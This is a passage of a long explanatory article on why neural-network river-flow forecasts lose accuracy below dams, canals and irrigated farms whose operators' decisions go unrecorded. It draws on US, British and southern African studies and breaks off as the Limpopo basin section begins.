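# How AI forecasts fail when other people's decisions shape the outcome: evidence from rivers and beyond

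## What does it take to forecast a river that people control?

Streamflow is the volume of water that passes a point on a river per unit of time. Emergency managers need streamflow forecasts hours or days before a flood, while water and power agencies in the dry western United States plan around forecasts made months ahead. *The physics of river prediction* (Fleming and Gupta, 2020) describes both uses. Since the late 2010s, neural networks that learn from weather and river records have outperformed many older hydrological models at forecasting streamflow.

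The flow of many rivers depends on people as well as on weather and terrain. Dam operators hold back and release water, farmers divert it onto fields, and cities pump it out. Ouyang, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Continental-scale streamflow modeling of basins with reservoirs*, report more than 800,000 dammed reservoirs worldwide, 90,000 of them in the United States. Dam operators, farmers and cities are all decision makers, meaning people, organisations or machines whose choices change the quantity that a forecaster wants to predict. A model that learns from past records has to deal with those choices somehow, whether it predicts river flow, electricity prices or the course of an illness. Rivers are a good place to study the problem because hydrologists understand much of the physics and gauges record the flow every day.

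### From rain to gauge

Rain falls on a watershed, the area of land that drains to a given point on a river (also called a basin or catchment). Some of the water runs over the ground and reaches the channel within hours. Some moves sideways through the soil. Some sinks to the water table and seeps out weeks or months later as base flow, which keeps many rivers running through dry spells. Plants take up some of the water, some evaporates, and snow holds water back until it melts.

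An instrument at the gauging station records the height of the water. Hydrologists convert height to flow with a rating curve, which they build from repeated measurements at that spot. Ice, debris and growing vegetation can change the relation between height and flow, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), so even "observed" flow is partly an estimate.

USGS's *Streamflow and the Water Cycle* includes a hydrograph, a plot of flow against time, for Peachtree Creek in Atlanta on 24 December 2002. About two inches of rain fell in a few hours, and the flow rose about 150-fold, from 43 to 6,630 cubic feet per second. A large river would have taken days to rise and fall.

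Fleming and Gupta give a simple model of how a natural watershed does this. It treats the soil, lakes, wetlands and aquifers as a single tank whose outflow Q is proportional to how full the tank is. Since the tank gains whatever comes in and loses whatever goes out,

inflow = Q + k × (rate of change of Q)

where k is a constant that sets how slowly the river responds to the weather. Real models add many more tanks and processes, but the character of the thing stays the same. Once the rain, the starting level and k are known, the flow follows, and nobody chooses anything.

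When there is a dam above the gauge, the outflow still depends on how full the reservoir is, but also on how far an operator opens the gates. The reservoir can hold a storm's runoff so that flow downstream doesn't rise, and releases to run the turbines can make flow high in a dry week. A canal diverts part of the river to fields, and some of that water drains back later, farther downstream. Pumping from the river reduces its flow at once, while pumping from a nearby well lowers the groundwater that supplies base flow and may reduce the river's flow much later. Fleming and Gupta mention a US Supreme Court case between Texas and New Mexico over the Rio Grande that depended partly on this connection between groundwater and the river.

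### How a neural network learns a river

Forecasters can either simulate the physics of river flow or use an algorithm to find the relation between weather and flow in past records. The algorithm is usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a time series one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps.

The memory is a list of numbers called cells. For each day the network computes three "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, from that day's inputs and its own previous output. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the day's output. For each cell,

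new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

A cell of this kind can act like a snowpack, filling through a cold January and emptying when the temperature rises in April. The network learns this behaviour without anyone programming it. It starts with random weights, takes in a run of daily weather data and outputs a flow. A loss function measures the squared gap between that output and the gauge record, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. This repeats up to a million times in some models.

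Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) established the method in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*. They trained a single network on 531 US basins. To predict one day's flow, the network used 270 days of data on rainfall, temperature, sunlight and humidity, and 27 fixed attributes of the basin, such as elevation, soil and forest cover. The attributes let the same network predict flow in both a desert wash and a mountain stream. Including them reduced from 28 to 2 the number of basins where an average network did no better than a constant guess at the mean flow.

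Kratzert and colleagues trained their model on the years from October 1999 to September 2008 and tested it on the decade before. The split matters because a large network can partly memorise its training data, so only its performance on withheld data gives a fair idea of its skill. Withholding years tests whether the model works in another period, and the harder test of withholding whole basins shows whether it works on a river with no gauge. Either result applies to future use only as far as the future resembles the test data. The choice of rivers also matters, and the 531 basins in this study came from a collection whose compilers had picked rivers with little human interference.

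Newer models are much larger. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global LSTM from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), trained on 18,588 basins with records from 1980 to 2019 and tested on 2021 to 2024 at the 2,003 basins that still had data. It uses five daily weather variables: rainfall, temperature, air pressure and two kinds of radiation. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) uses the same five in one of its set-ups for southern Africa. None of these variables records a human action. AIFL's 203 fixed attributes do include the degree of regulation, which is upstream reservoir storage divided by the basin's mean annual runoff (at 0.1, the reservoirs hold about a month of flow). The network's inputs therefore reflect how much water the dams can hold, but not what an operator did yesterday.

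### Scoring a forecast

Hydrologists mostly use two scores. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the mean observed flow every day:

NSE = 1 − Σ(forecast − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a forecast worse than the constant guess scores below 0. The following example uses four invented days on a river, with a storm on the third day. In the first case there is no dam, and in the second a dam operator holds back most of the storm water for a day. Flows are in cubic metres per second.

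| Day | Forecast | Observed, no dam | Observed, storm held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 40 |

Without the dam, the squared errors are 4, 4, 36 and 16, which add up to 60. The mean observed flow is 20, and the squared distances from it add up to 600, so NSE is 1 − 60/600 = 0.9, an excellent score. Adding the dam doesn't change the rain, the forecast or the total volume of water, but the single decision to wait a day raises the sum of squared errors to 1,260 and lowers NSE to −1.1.

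The Kling-Gupta efficiency, or KGE, splits the error into parts:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between forecast and observation, which mostly reflects timing; α is the ratio of their standard deviations; and β is the ratio of their means. In the example, KGE drops from 0.70 to −0.46. The α and β terms are identical in both cases, so the entire drop comes from r, which suggests that the water came at the wrong time rather than in the wrong amount.

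Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) show in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that NSE and KGE scores can't be read on the same scale. Guessing the mean flow every day scores 0 on NSE but about −0.41 on KGE, so a forecast with a slightly negative KGE can still beat that guess. They also added a fixed amount to every day's flow in real hydrographs, which gave an NSE of −0.95 and a KGE of 0.61 on a steady river, and an NSE of 0.96 and a KGE of 0.03 on a very flashy one.

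River forecasts have errors even when nobody controls the river, because the weather forecasts they rely on have errors. Taccari and colleagues found that AIFL's median score on a modified KGE falls from 0.66 with weather forecasts made one day ahead to 0.215 with those made ten days ahead.

### Where the decision maker comes in

Below a dam or a canal, two relations govern the flow:

flow = f(weather, stored water, action)

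action = rule(information, goals, forecast)

Forecasting a river that people control takes physics and a decision rule, which is how a decision maker turns information and goals into an action. For a reservoir, the information might be the water level, the inflow and the date, and the goals might be to avoid a flood in spring and still have water for farmers in August. The forecast is also an input to the rule, because many operators look at one before they act.

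The rules that reservoir operators follow may not all be written down. *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes reservoir operation as a mixture of formal rule curves, which set target water levels, and the operator's own judgement. Outsiders often cannot reconstruct either part. Storage levels and release schedules are frequently not public, as *Do reservoir-influenced gauges need explicit consideration in machine learning models?* (Ruparell, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) points out. Large-scale hydrological models in general still represent human actions crudely, according to *Advancing the Representation of Human Actions* (Galelli, Turner and colleagues, 2025).

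A model that reads only weather can still forecast a river below a dam if the operator follows a steady rule and everything the rule depends on (the water level, the season) follows from past weather. The operator's action is then also a function of past weather, and an LSTM can learn the combined effect without any record of the gates. For prediction, the dam is like a lake, another slow part of the landscape. Forecasts can go wrong when one of those conditions fails, which can happen in four main ways.

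The first is a hidden decision, where the action is unseen and cannot be inferred from the inputs. For canals, Ouyang and colleagues could work out from written remarks about each gauge whether anyone diverted water, but no data existed on how much.

The rules for operating a dam also change. If a regulator orders a dam to release more water for fish, the same rain and reservoir level will produce a different flow from the one in the training record. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that changes in reservoir policy explain part of their model's error where storage is large, but they did not test this.

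An operating rule can also depend on the forecast itself. Fleming and Gupta note that dam operators use flood forecasts daily, for example to decide whether to spill water before a storm arrives. If the operator spills early enough, the predicted flood may never reach the town downstream. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that using the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

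Finally, the decision maker may compete with the forecaster. Hydropower operators time their releases partly by the price of electricity, so a trader who forecasts those releases to bet on the price could be competing with a dam owner who earns more when the trader is wrong. Early spilling is different because an operator who empties a reservoir before a storm gains nothing from the forecaster's mistakes.

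### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can come from a change in the inputs or in how they lead to outcomes.

A drought more severe than any in the training years changes the model's inputs. The river still responds to rain as it always did, but the model has few examples of such dry conditions to learn from. AIFL's inputs changed for a different reason. Its developers first trained it on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, but a working system has to run on weather forecasts, which can give different rainfall. The gap between the two rainfall distributions was 4.5% of the average rainfall on a wet day for the median basin and 64% for the worst.

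Taccari and colleagues therefore trained the network a second time on four years of archived forecasts. Mean modified KGE across the test basins rose from 0.21 to 0.44. Almost all of the gain came from basins where the first version had failed badly, and the score fell noticeably in 22.7% of basins. On New Zealand's Hokitika River, the relation between the rain figures and the flow changed along with the inputs. The forecasts exaggerated the rain peaks, so the network had to learn that a given rain figure now meant less water, even though the river itself had not changed.

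When an operator adopts a new rule, the same weather as in the training years can produce a different flow. This change is harder to detect than a difference in rainfall data. Taccari and colleagues could compare two sets of rainfall data without looking at river gauges, but such a comparison can't reveal a new release policy. Unless somebody tells the forecaster about the policy, it shows up only in the forecast errors, after the water has gone past.

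Hidden decisions can make a forecast inaccurate even without distribution shift. If irrigators have always opened their gates on days that can't be predicted from the model's inputs, the training years and the test years contain the same unexplained variation. The model will be about as wrong in both, and retraining it on newer data of the same kind will not help.

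## Which water decisions go unrecorded, and what does a missing decision do to a forecast?

If a hidden decision was recorded, a forecaster can add the record to the model's inputs. Some dam operators, for example, publish their daily releases. But many other decisions about water are never recorded, or the forecaster can't get the records.

### Dams and canals

Global databases give the location and dimensions of tens of thousands of dams, and sometimes their purpose, such as flood control or hydropower. Galelli and colleagues point out that these databases don't include inflow, storage over time, operating rules or releases. Large-scale hydrological models therefore estimate releases with generic rules based on a reservoir's purpose or capacity.

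In *ResOpsUS, a dataset of historical reservoir operations in the contiguous United States*, Steyaert, Condon and colleagues (2022) obtained daily operating records for 679 of the more than 52,000 dams they count (the national inventory lists over 90,000). About half of the records came from agencies' websites, and the rest came from dam operators, through emails, phone calls and several Freedom of Information Act requests. Only 519 of the dams had records of outflow, and 321 had records of inflow. The collection includes few dams but covers more than half of the storage in large US reservoirs. Most of the gaps are at smaller dams with independent operators, which are common in the Northeast and Midwest. *Revised monthly energy generation estimates for 1,500 hydroelectric power plants* drew on the same collection and found suitable release data for only 180 reservoirs.

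A reservoir record can also exist and still leave the decision out. If one ignores rain on the lake and seepage through the ground,

change in storage = inflow − releases − withdrawals − evaporation

In the semi-arid Brazilian state of Paraíba, the water agency's file gives each reservoir's level and volume but none of the four terms on the right, according to *Complexity-Entropy Characterization of Storage Dynamics in Semiarid Reservoirs*. If the volume falls by a million cubic metres, the water may have flowed downstream, been piped to a city or evaporated. Satellite estimates of storage have the same limitation.

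Spain's automatic monitoring system reports water levels, inflows and outflows. *Modelling Stochastic Inflow Patterns to a Reservoir* (2025) notes in a case study of the Quiebrajano reservoir in Jaén that the system lacks information on management decisions. A forecaster there can see how much water the operator released last week but not why, and next week's release depends on the reason.

Small dams are often missing from the databases. Lehner, Beames and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Dam Watch database of river barrier and reservoir information*, list 41,145 barriers and consider the list complete only for reservoirs with a surface above 10 square kilometres. Extrapolating from the sizes of known reservoirs, they estimate that the world has 4.4 million reservoirs larger than a tenth of a hectare, and perhaps 27 million larger than a hundredth of a hectare. Counting all 4.4 million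 would add only about 700 cubic kilometres of storage to the 7,420 already in the database, a small share of the world's total. On a small river, though, a few dozen missing ponds may catch much of the runoff from a storm.

Many of these small reservoirs are farm ponds. *Including Methane Emissions from Agricultural Ponds in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* gives a 2021 figure of 1.76 million ponds for Australia, based on a neural network search of satellite images. *Exploring Uncharted Waters* reports more than 2 million in the central United States, many of them hard to map because they are dry for part of the time. Even a complete map would not show when each farmer fills a pond or pumps it out.

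Canals and tunnels also carry water from one river basin to another. Galelli and colleagues know of no global database that gives the location, capacity and actual volume of these transfers. Global models usually subtract the water a farm or city uses from the nearest river or lake, so they subtract it from the wrong river when the supply comes through a canal from far away.

### Farms, wells and cities

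Only a handful of countries, among them the United States and China, publish detailed figures on irrigation withdrawals. For the Mekong basin, *A synthesis of hydroclimatic, ecological, and socioeconomic data for transdisciplinary research* found no specific dataset on irrigated area or irrigation water use, so studies of the Mekong rely on global estimates. Puy, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *The delusive accuracy of global irrigation water withdrawal estimates*, explain how modellers produce such estimates. In simplified form,

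withdrawal = irrigated area × (crop water use − useful rainfall) / irrigation efficiency

where irrigation efficiency is the share of the diverted water that the crop actually consumes.

None of these quantities is well known. One map may show 30 hectares of irrigated land in a grid cell (one of the squares into which a global model divides the land) where another shows more than 8,000. For India as a whole, the maps range from 15 to 88 million hectares. Researchers have about 40 equations for the reference evaporation rate, which is used to calculate crop water use, and they disagree about which works best where. Some large models use an irrigation efficiency of 0.38 for China, but Puy and colleagues find that anything from 0.04 to 0.77 is defensible. Because the models divide by efficiency to calculate withdrawals, that range alone could make the estimate for China almost ten times as large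 as the usual one, or half as large.

Puy and colleagues then varied all the inputs together for wheat in a single grid cell in Uvalde County, Texas, on a single day in January. Average inputs gave a withdrawal of 8,600 cubic metres, but the full range ran from 1,400 to 40,000. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) report in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* that estimates of irrigation withdrawals worldwide range from 1,000 to 5,000 cubic kilometres a year. They put irrigation's share of all freshwater withdrawals between 45% and 90%, while scientific papers and policy documents routinely repeat 70%.

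Wrong assumptions about farmers' choices can lead to large errors in estimates of a drought's effects. In 2016 the African Risk Capacity model, which helped determine insurance payouts for drought in Malawi, assumed that farmers grew a slow-maturing variety of maize, when they favoured fast-maturing ones. It also did not account for when the dry spells came in the crop's growth cycle. According to Puy and colleagues, the model's estimate of the number of people affected was off by a factor of more than 100, and about six million people went without payouts.

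For any one river, modellers calculate irrigation estimates from the weather, the calendar and a few fixed numbers. The estimates therefore add almost nothing to a river forecast from a neural network that already uses weather data and has learned the seasons. They also show only what the crops probably needed on a given day, not whether the farmers opened their gates.

Groundwater is hardly better documented. US farms drew on 456,058 irrigation wells in 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture's survey *Irrigation and Water Management*. These wells supplied 54% of the country's irrigation water, but only 36% of them had flow meters, leaving about 290,000 unmetered. Even a meter is of little use to a forecaster unless someone reads it often and publishes the readings.

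Measurements of canal water are also incomplete. USDA's *Irrigation Organizations* found that in every survey region except the Pacific, more than 20% of the organisations that deliver water to farms don't measure those deliveries. Most organisations do measure the water entering their systems. If they share that measurement, it is more useful for a river forecast than delivery data because it shows how much water left the river.

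Vanham, Gunathilake and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial and sectoral water demand assessment for the African continent*, found the same problem with cities and industry. When they checked Aquastat, the United Nations database of national water statistics, it had a figure for power stations' cooling water withdrawals for only one of 49 African countries, Zimbabwe.

### Why the records are missing

Farmers generally don't have to meter what they take from a river or a well, Vanham and colleagues write, and Africa's farms have millions of separate withdrawal points. Metering all of them would be expensive. Some farmers have resisted metering. One Oklahoman told KCUR (2023), a public radio station in Kansas City, that calling for well meters ten years earlier would probably have got them "asked to leave Oklahoma", though farmers had since begun to agree.

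Companies and utilities often have data on water use but keep it private. According to Vanham and colleagues, mines and factories treat their water use as proprietary because publication could help competitors or provoke a public backlash. Water utilities cite privacy and non-disclosure agreements. When the researchers contacted water companies in some of Africa's larger cities, most declined to share data.

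Governments also withhold records. *Transitioning from MODIS to VIIRS Global Water Reservoir Product*, which describes a satellite dataset of reservoirs, attributes much of the secrecy to reservoirs' strategic and geopolitical importance. Access is particularly difficult in river basins that cross borders, which cover almost half of the world's land. A downstream country wants to know how much water its upstream neighbour is holding back, but the neighbour may not want to disclose it. Security rules can also differ between types of data within one country. South Korea's water corporation publishes clean hourly data for the Daecheong reservoir, but users abroad may be unable to open some official map files of the country's rivers and basins, according to *Comparison of scenario reduction approaches for reservoir inflow timeseries*.

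Some records are public in principle but scattered. Steyaert and colleagues had to combine files from at least 40 US agencies, in many formats and covering different variables and periods. A patient forecaster can combine scattered records, but nobody can find out how much water was pumped each day from a well that never had a meter.

### The error that more weather data can't remove

Suppose a forecaster has a perfect record of the weather, W, for every point in the basin up to today. Two days with exactly the same W can still have different flows, because the operator did different things. If Q is the flow, the law of total variance splits its variation in two:

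Var(Q) = Var(E[Q | W]) + E[Var(Q | W)]

E[Q | W] is the average flow over all days with weather history W, so Var(E[Q | W]) is the variation in flow that the weather accounts for. E[Var(Q | W)] is the average spread in flow among days with the same weather history.

Now take any forecast g(W) that uses only the weather. Its mean squared error is

E[(Q − g(W))²] = E[Var(Q | W)] + E[(E[Q | W] − g(W))²]

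Training reduces the last term, which reaches zero when the network outputs exactly E[Q | W]. A longer training record or a better network can help with that term only. The forecast g doesn't appear in E[Var(Q | W)] at all, so no choice of g can make it smaller. Real weather data are less complete than W, and more rain gauges would bring the forecaster closer to this limit but not past it. The best NSE that any weather-only model can reach is therefore

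1 − E[Var(Q | W)] / Var(Q)

People aren't responsible for all of the remaining spread, since river gauges make errors too. Applying the same law again, with A for the action, separates the two:

E[Var(Q | W)] = E[Var(E[Q | W, A] | W)] + E[Var(Q | W, A)]

Hidden decisions contribute the term E[Var(E[Q | W, A] | W)], which a record of the actions would remove. The term E[Var(Q | W, A)] would remain even if the forecaster knew every action the operator took.

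In an invented example, a reservoir receives 40 units of water every day. The operator releases 10 units on five days of the week and 115 on the other two, and picks those two days at random. Each week 280 units flow in and 280 flow out, so the reservoir neither fills up nor runs dry.

The weather never changes the inflow, so a weather-only model can only predict the same flow every day. The constant with the least squared error is the mean, 40. That forecast is 30 units too high on five days and 75 too low on two, which gives an error variance of (5 × 30² + 2 × 75²)/7 = 2,250. The flow has the same variance, so NSE is 0. One week of records is enough to learn this forecast, and a longer record would not improve it.

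The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Forecast | Days exactly right per week | Mean squared error | NSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 every day | 0 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 10 every day | 5 | 3,150 | −0.4 |
| Best forecast from the week's earlier flows | 2 on average | 1,653 | 0.27 |
| Operator's schedule known | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The constant forecast with the best score is 40 units, a flow the river never carries, so it is wrong every day. Always predicting 10 is right five days out of seven but scores worse, because squaring heavily penalizes the two large misses. A network trained on squared error will therefore predict a flow that never occurs. If a town downstream floods at 100 units, this forecast will never warn it. A more informative forecast would give a five-in-seven chance of 10 units and a two-in-seven chance of 115.

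The third row is for a forecaster who reads the river gauge every evening and knows that each week has exactly two large releases. Once both have happened, the rest of the week is certain. Flow measurements can therefore reveal things about the operator that weather records cannot. They help more when the operator follows a more regular pattern. If each day's release were an independent draw with the same odds, yesterday's flow would not improve the forecast, and the error variance would return to 2,250.

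Hidden decisions can cause equally large errors on a river where the forecast scores well. Suppose an undammed tributary joins below the reservoir, and the model perfectly predicts the tributary's flow, which has a variance of 20,250. The total variance is now 22,500 and NSE rises to 0.9, but the forecast errors are exactly as large as before. A high NSE on a flashy river is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the dam well.

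Some social scientists have tried to fill gaps in data on human behaviour by asking language models to answer as if they were people. Schück (2026), in *A perspective on using large language models for human data*, urges water researchers to use this method cautiously. In studies from 2023 and 2025, language models could reproduce a group's average answers to opinion surveys but captured less of the variation between people. Those studies tested older models and did not involve water. If the same weakness applied to irrigators, the method would supply an average, which the forecaster can already learn from the flow record, but miss the day-to-day differences that cause forecast errors.

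### Decisions that follow the weather

Unlike the operator in the example, irrigators usually respond to the weather, because crops need more water in a drought. The model can therefore learn part of their hidden decision from the weather, but it treats what it learns as a property of the river.

On another invented river, half of all weeks are dry and half are wet. Without farms, the river would carry 50 units of water in a dry week and 90 in a wet one. Farmers take 40 units in three out of every four dry weeks.

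| Week | Share of all weeks | Natural flow | Farmers take | Observed flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, farmers irrigate | 3/8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Dry, farmers don't irrigate | 1/8 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wet | 1/2 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A model given only weather data will predict 90 in wet weeks and 20 in dry ones, 20 being the average of three weeks at 10 and one at 50. Its NSE is 0.89. Its forecasts imply that a dry week lowers the river by 70 units, but the weather lowers it by only 40, and the farmers account for the other 30 on average. The model has no record of irrigation, so dry weather serves as a proxy for it. The farmers skip irrigation in one dry week in four, and the proxy can't capture that decision, so it stays in the error.

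The proxy is useful as long as the farmers keep their habits. It makes the forecast more accurate than a perfect simulation of the natural river, which would predict 50 units in every dry week. Tests on withheld years won't show that the forecast relies on a proxy, because the farmers had the same habits in those years.

The model fails when a question depends on separating the river's natural flow from the farmers' withdrawals. For example, a planner might ask how much water the river would carry in a dry week if the farms closed. The model would predict 20 units, but the right answer is 50. A model trained on many basins could also subtract irrigation water in a dry valley with no farms, if its inputs don't distinguish that valley from irrigated ones.

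The proxy could also fail in a severe drought. Vanham and colleagues note that farmers may not have enough water in dry periods to irrigate their crops in full. Withdrawals may then rise as the weather gets drier, but fall once the canals run low. A network trained on data with only moderate droughts has learned only the rise, so in a worse drought it may keep subtracting more water even as withdrawals fall. Galelli and colleagues list the shortage of data on this kind of under-irrigation among the gaps that modellers need to fill.

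Hydropower releases, like irrigation, could be mistaken for an effect of the weather. On a hot afternoon people turn on their air conditioning, demand for electricity rises, and a hydropower operator may release more water through the turbines. A network with temperature among its inputs could learn that heat raises the river. On a river fed by melting snow, that would seem physically plausible because heat also increases snowmelt.

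More flow records of the same kind can't separate the two causes. In a dry week the model learns only the natural flow minus the average withdrawal. A natural flow of 50 units and a withdrawal of 30 leave 20, but so do 60 and 40, or 20 and no withdrawal. To tell these apart, a forecaster needs measured withdrawals, flow records from before the farms existed, or a trustworthy physical model of the natural river. Calculated irrigation estimates could help in principle, but for the grid cell in Texas the highest plausible estimate was almost 30 times the lowest.

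## How well do AI models forecast dammed and irrigated rivers?

Early tests of LSTMs on rivers mostly used basins with little human interference, so the high scores showed little about how well the models predict flow in dammed rivers. Ouyang and colleagues ran what they believed was the first continent-wide test that included dammed rivers. They trained one LSTM on data from the 1990s and tested it on data from the 2000s, using 3,557 basins across the contiguous United States, 83% of which had dams. The inputs were daily weather and 30 fixed attributes of each basin, including the storage capacity of its dams. The model had no records of dam releases and no recent flow measurements.

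The LSTM's median NSE was 0.74, about as high as LSTMs had scored on nearly natural rivers. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reservoirs to reduce its accuracy more. An older hydrological model that US forecasters use had a median of 0.65 on nearly natural basins alone. On California's Russian River near Hopland, downstream of a major dam, the LSTM scored 0.88, whereas an earlier study had often found negative scores at that gauge.

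### Which dams are hard to forecast?

Ouyang and colleagues sorted the basins by degree of regulation.

| Degree of regulation | Number of basins | Median NSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no dams) | 610 | 0.72 |
| Below 0.1 | 1,762 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 or more | 1,185 | 0.64 |

The dividing line of 0.1 is equivalent to storing about a month's flow. Operators with less storage than that can delay water by days or weeks, but they can't save much water from a wet winter for a dry summer. Operators with more storage have more choices, and forecasts for their rivers are worse.

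The model scored better in basins with small reservoirs than in basins with none. The researchers favour the explanation that a small reservoir makes a river easier to forecast by absorbing the sudden peaks after heavy rain, which are difficult to model. They also considered whether small reservoirs might be concentrated in the mountains, where the model does well anyway, but when they mapped the western states, the two kinds of basin were mixed together. The model did at least as well in basins with many dams as in basins with few, which suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from one or a few large reservoirs.

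Forecast accuracy also depended on what the dams were for. Reservoirs for recreation or water supply were the easiest, probably because their storage changes little from day to day. The hardest were irrigation reservoirs, hydropower dams, and ponds for farms and firefighting. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model struggled with hydropower because it lacked electricity prices, and with irrigation because it lacked the timing and amount of water use. Basins where ponds made up most of the storage scored poorly even if the ponds held little water in total, perhaps because each pond has its own owner with different habits. Only 66 basins were in that category, though.

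Diversions lowered the median NSE from 0.78 to 0.76 where storage was small, and from 0.65 to 0.62 where it was large. These modest differences may understate the effect, because the researchers didn't know how much water each canal diverted. They treated a canal that takes a tenth of the river the same as one that takes nearly all of it, and they didn't count canals missing from the gauge's remarks.

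### What happens without dammed rivers in the training data?

Ouyang and colleagues also trained a network on about 300 basins without dams. Its median NSE was 0.65 on those same basins in later years and 0.51 on other undammed basins, so it did worse on unfamiliar rivers even without dams. The median fell to −0.06 on basins with small reservoirs and, in a parallel run, was −0.19 on basins with large reservoirs. Guessing the mean flow every day would have scored higher in both cases. Scores improved greatly when the researchers mixed dammed basins into the training set.

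Dammed rivers do behave differently, but part of this collapse may be an artefact of the inputs. Every basin in the training set had zeros for its dam attributes, so the network could not learn what other values mean. That alone could have made its forecasts wrong when it received a dammed basin's storage figures.

A network trained on the standard research collection of nearly natural basins also failed badly, both on dammed basins and on undammed basins outside the collection. Dams can't explain the failure on undammed basins, but other human influences might, since the collection also excludes rivers with diversions and other disturbances.

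### British rivers in matched pairs

The American basins with large reservoirs may differ from the undammed ones in climate, size and terrain, so the dams may not be the cause of their lower scores. To address this, Ruparell and colleagues matched each of 153 gauges in Great Britain that had a reservoir upstream with the nearest available gauge that had none, using only dates when both gauges had data. The two groups were similar in catchment area, rainfall, soil and land cover.

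The researchers then divided the gauges into training, validation and test sets, with about 15% in the test set. They kept each catchment and each pair within a single set so that a model couldn't learn about a test river from another gauge a few kilometres upstream. The models used 90 days of weather data and fixed attributes such as reservoir capacity and average water withdrawals, but no flow records from the rivers they had to predict.

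They trained one LSTM on the reservoir gauges, one on the other gauges and one on both. The table gives median scores on the test gauges. The flow ratio, the β term in KGE, is above 1 when the forecasts are too high on average.

| Training gauges | Tested with reservoirs: NSE | KGE | Flow ratio | Tested without reservoirs: NSE | KGE | Flow ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With reservoirs | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
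| Without reservoirs | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

Ruparell and colleagues calculated these scores over 90-day windows instead of the whole record, so they aren't directly comparable with the American scores. On rivers with reservoirs, training on other rivers with reservoirs raised the median KGE from 0.69 to 0.81, with the largest gain at the gauges that were hardest to forecast. None of the test rivers were in the training data, so the network must have learned something about regulated rivers in general.

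Most of that gain seems to come from getting the amount of water right. The model trained without reservoirs had a median correlation of 0.90 with the observed flow, against 0.92 for the one trained with them, so its timing was nearly as good, but its forecasts were typically 10% too high. The model trained only on reservoir gauges typically forecast 9% too little water on the other rivers, apparently because it had learned to allow for water losses that don't occur on those rivers.

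The missing water may not be due to the reservoirs alone. To keep the comparison group close to natural, the researchers excluded gauges without reservoirs if people withdrew more than 0.2 millimetres of water a day from the catchment. They set no such limit for the reservoir gauges, so the two groups can also differ in how much water people take. Reservoirs and withdrawals are both human influences, so the result still shows that a network can learn the average effect of people on a river, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dams.

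Ruparell and colleagues examined which fixed attributes the models relied on, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how far each input's departure from its average shifts the forecast. At reservoir gauges, the share of the catchment that drains through a reservoir was among the top three attributes for the models trained with reservoir gauges. It wasn't in the top ten for the model trained without them, which relied on soil properties instead. The model trained on both groups relied on reservoir attributes at reservoir gauges and on rainfall elsewhere.

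The researchers also tried building the distinction between kinds of river into the network. They used a Hydra-LSTM, which has a shared body and separate output sections, called heads, for different kinds of river. On reservoir gauges, the head trained only on reservoirs and the general-purpose head both had a median KGE of 0.80. An ordinary LSTM trained on both kinds of river did about as well, at least when there were equal numbers of each.

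### Vyrnwy and Gwyfrai

Two of the reservoir gauges, both in Wales, had very different results. At Gwyfrai at Bontnewydd, most models had an NSE above 0.9 and captured the timing and shape of high flows. Less than half of the catchment drains through the three reservoirs upstream, which together can hold only about 2% of a year's rain, roughly a week's worth. The model trained without reservoirs still got the timing right but made the peaks too high.

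The gauge at Vyrnwy is below a single large reservoir that receives all the water from the gauge's 74-square-kilometre catchment and can hold about 40% of a year's rain. For most of the year almost no water flows past the gauge, and then the operator makes a short, sharp release. Every model predicted too much water during the long dry stretches and missed the timing of the releases. The only advantage of the models trained with reservoirs was that they overestimated the flow by less.

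The forecasts fall between the usual low flow and the occasional surge, as one would expect when a hidden decision determines the flow. Ruparell and colleagues attribute the releases to decisions about energy, conservation and water supply, none of which were in the model's inputs.

The size of the failure is less certain. The paper's main text gives NSE scores from −15.7 to −4.4 over 90-day windows, but the caption of the Vyrnwy hydrographs gives 0.08 as the highest score. These scores may refer to different periods. Short windows can also exaggerate a failure at a gauge like this one. If the flow hardly changes for three months, its mean is an almost perfect guess, and even a small error in the forecast flow produces a very negative NSE. Even the highest score, 0.08, would be barely better than guessing the mean.

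Apart from the operator's decisions, the models were also limited by using only 90 days of weather, which isn't enough to work out how full a reservoir is when it can store nearly five months of rain. A longer window might help with that, but it wouldn't reveal a decision to generate electricity on a particular day, so the models probably still couldn't predict the timing of releases. Judging from this one reservoir, the main problem is missing information.

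### Irrigated basins in Africa and China

Few studies have tested these models in heavily irrigated basins. One of the most recent, *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, covers a dry region with at least 345 dams, extensive irrigation and large transfers of water from other basins. It trained LSTMs on data from 53 gauges in the South African part of the basin and tested them on data from late 2013 to 2024.

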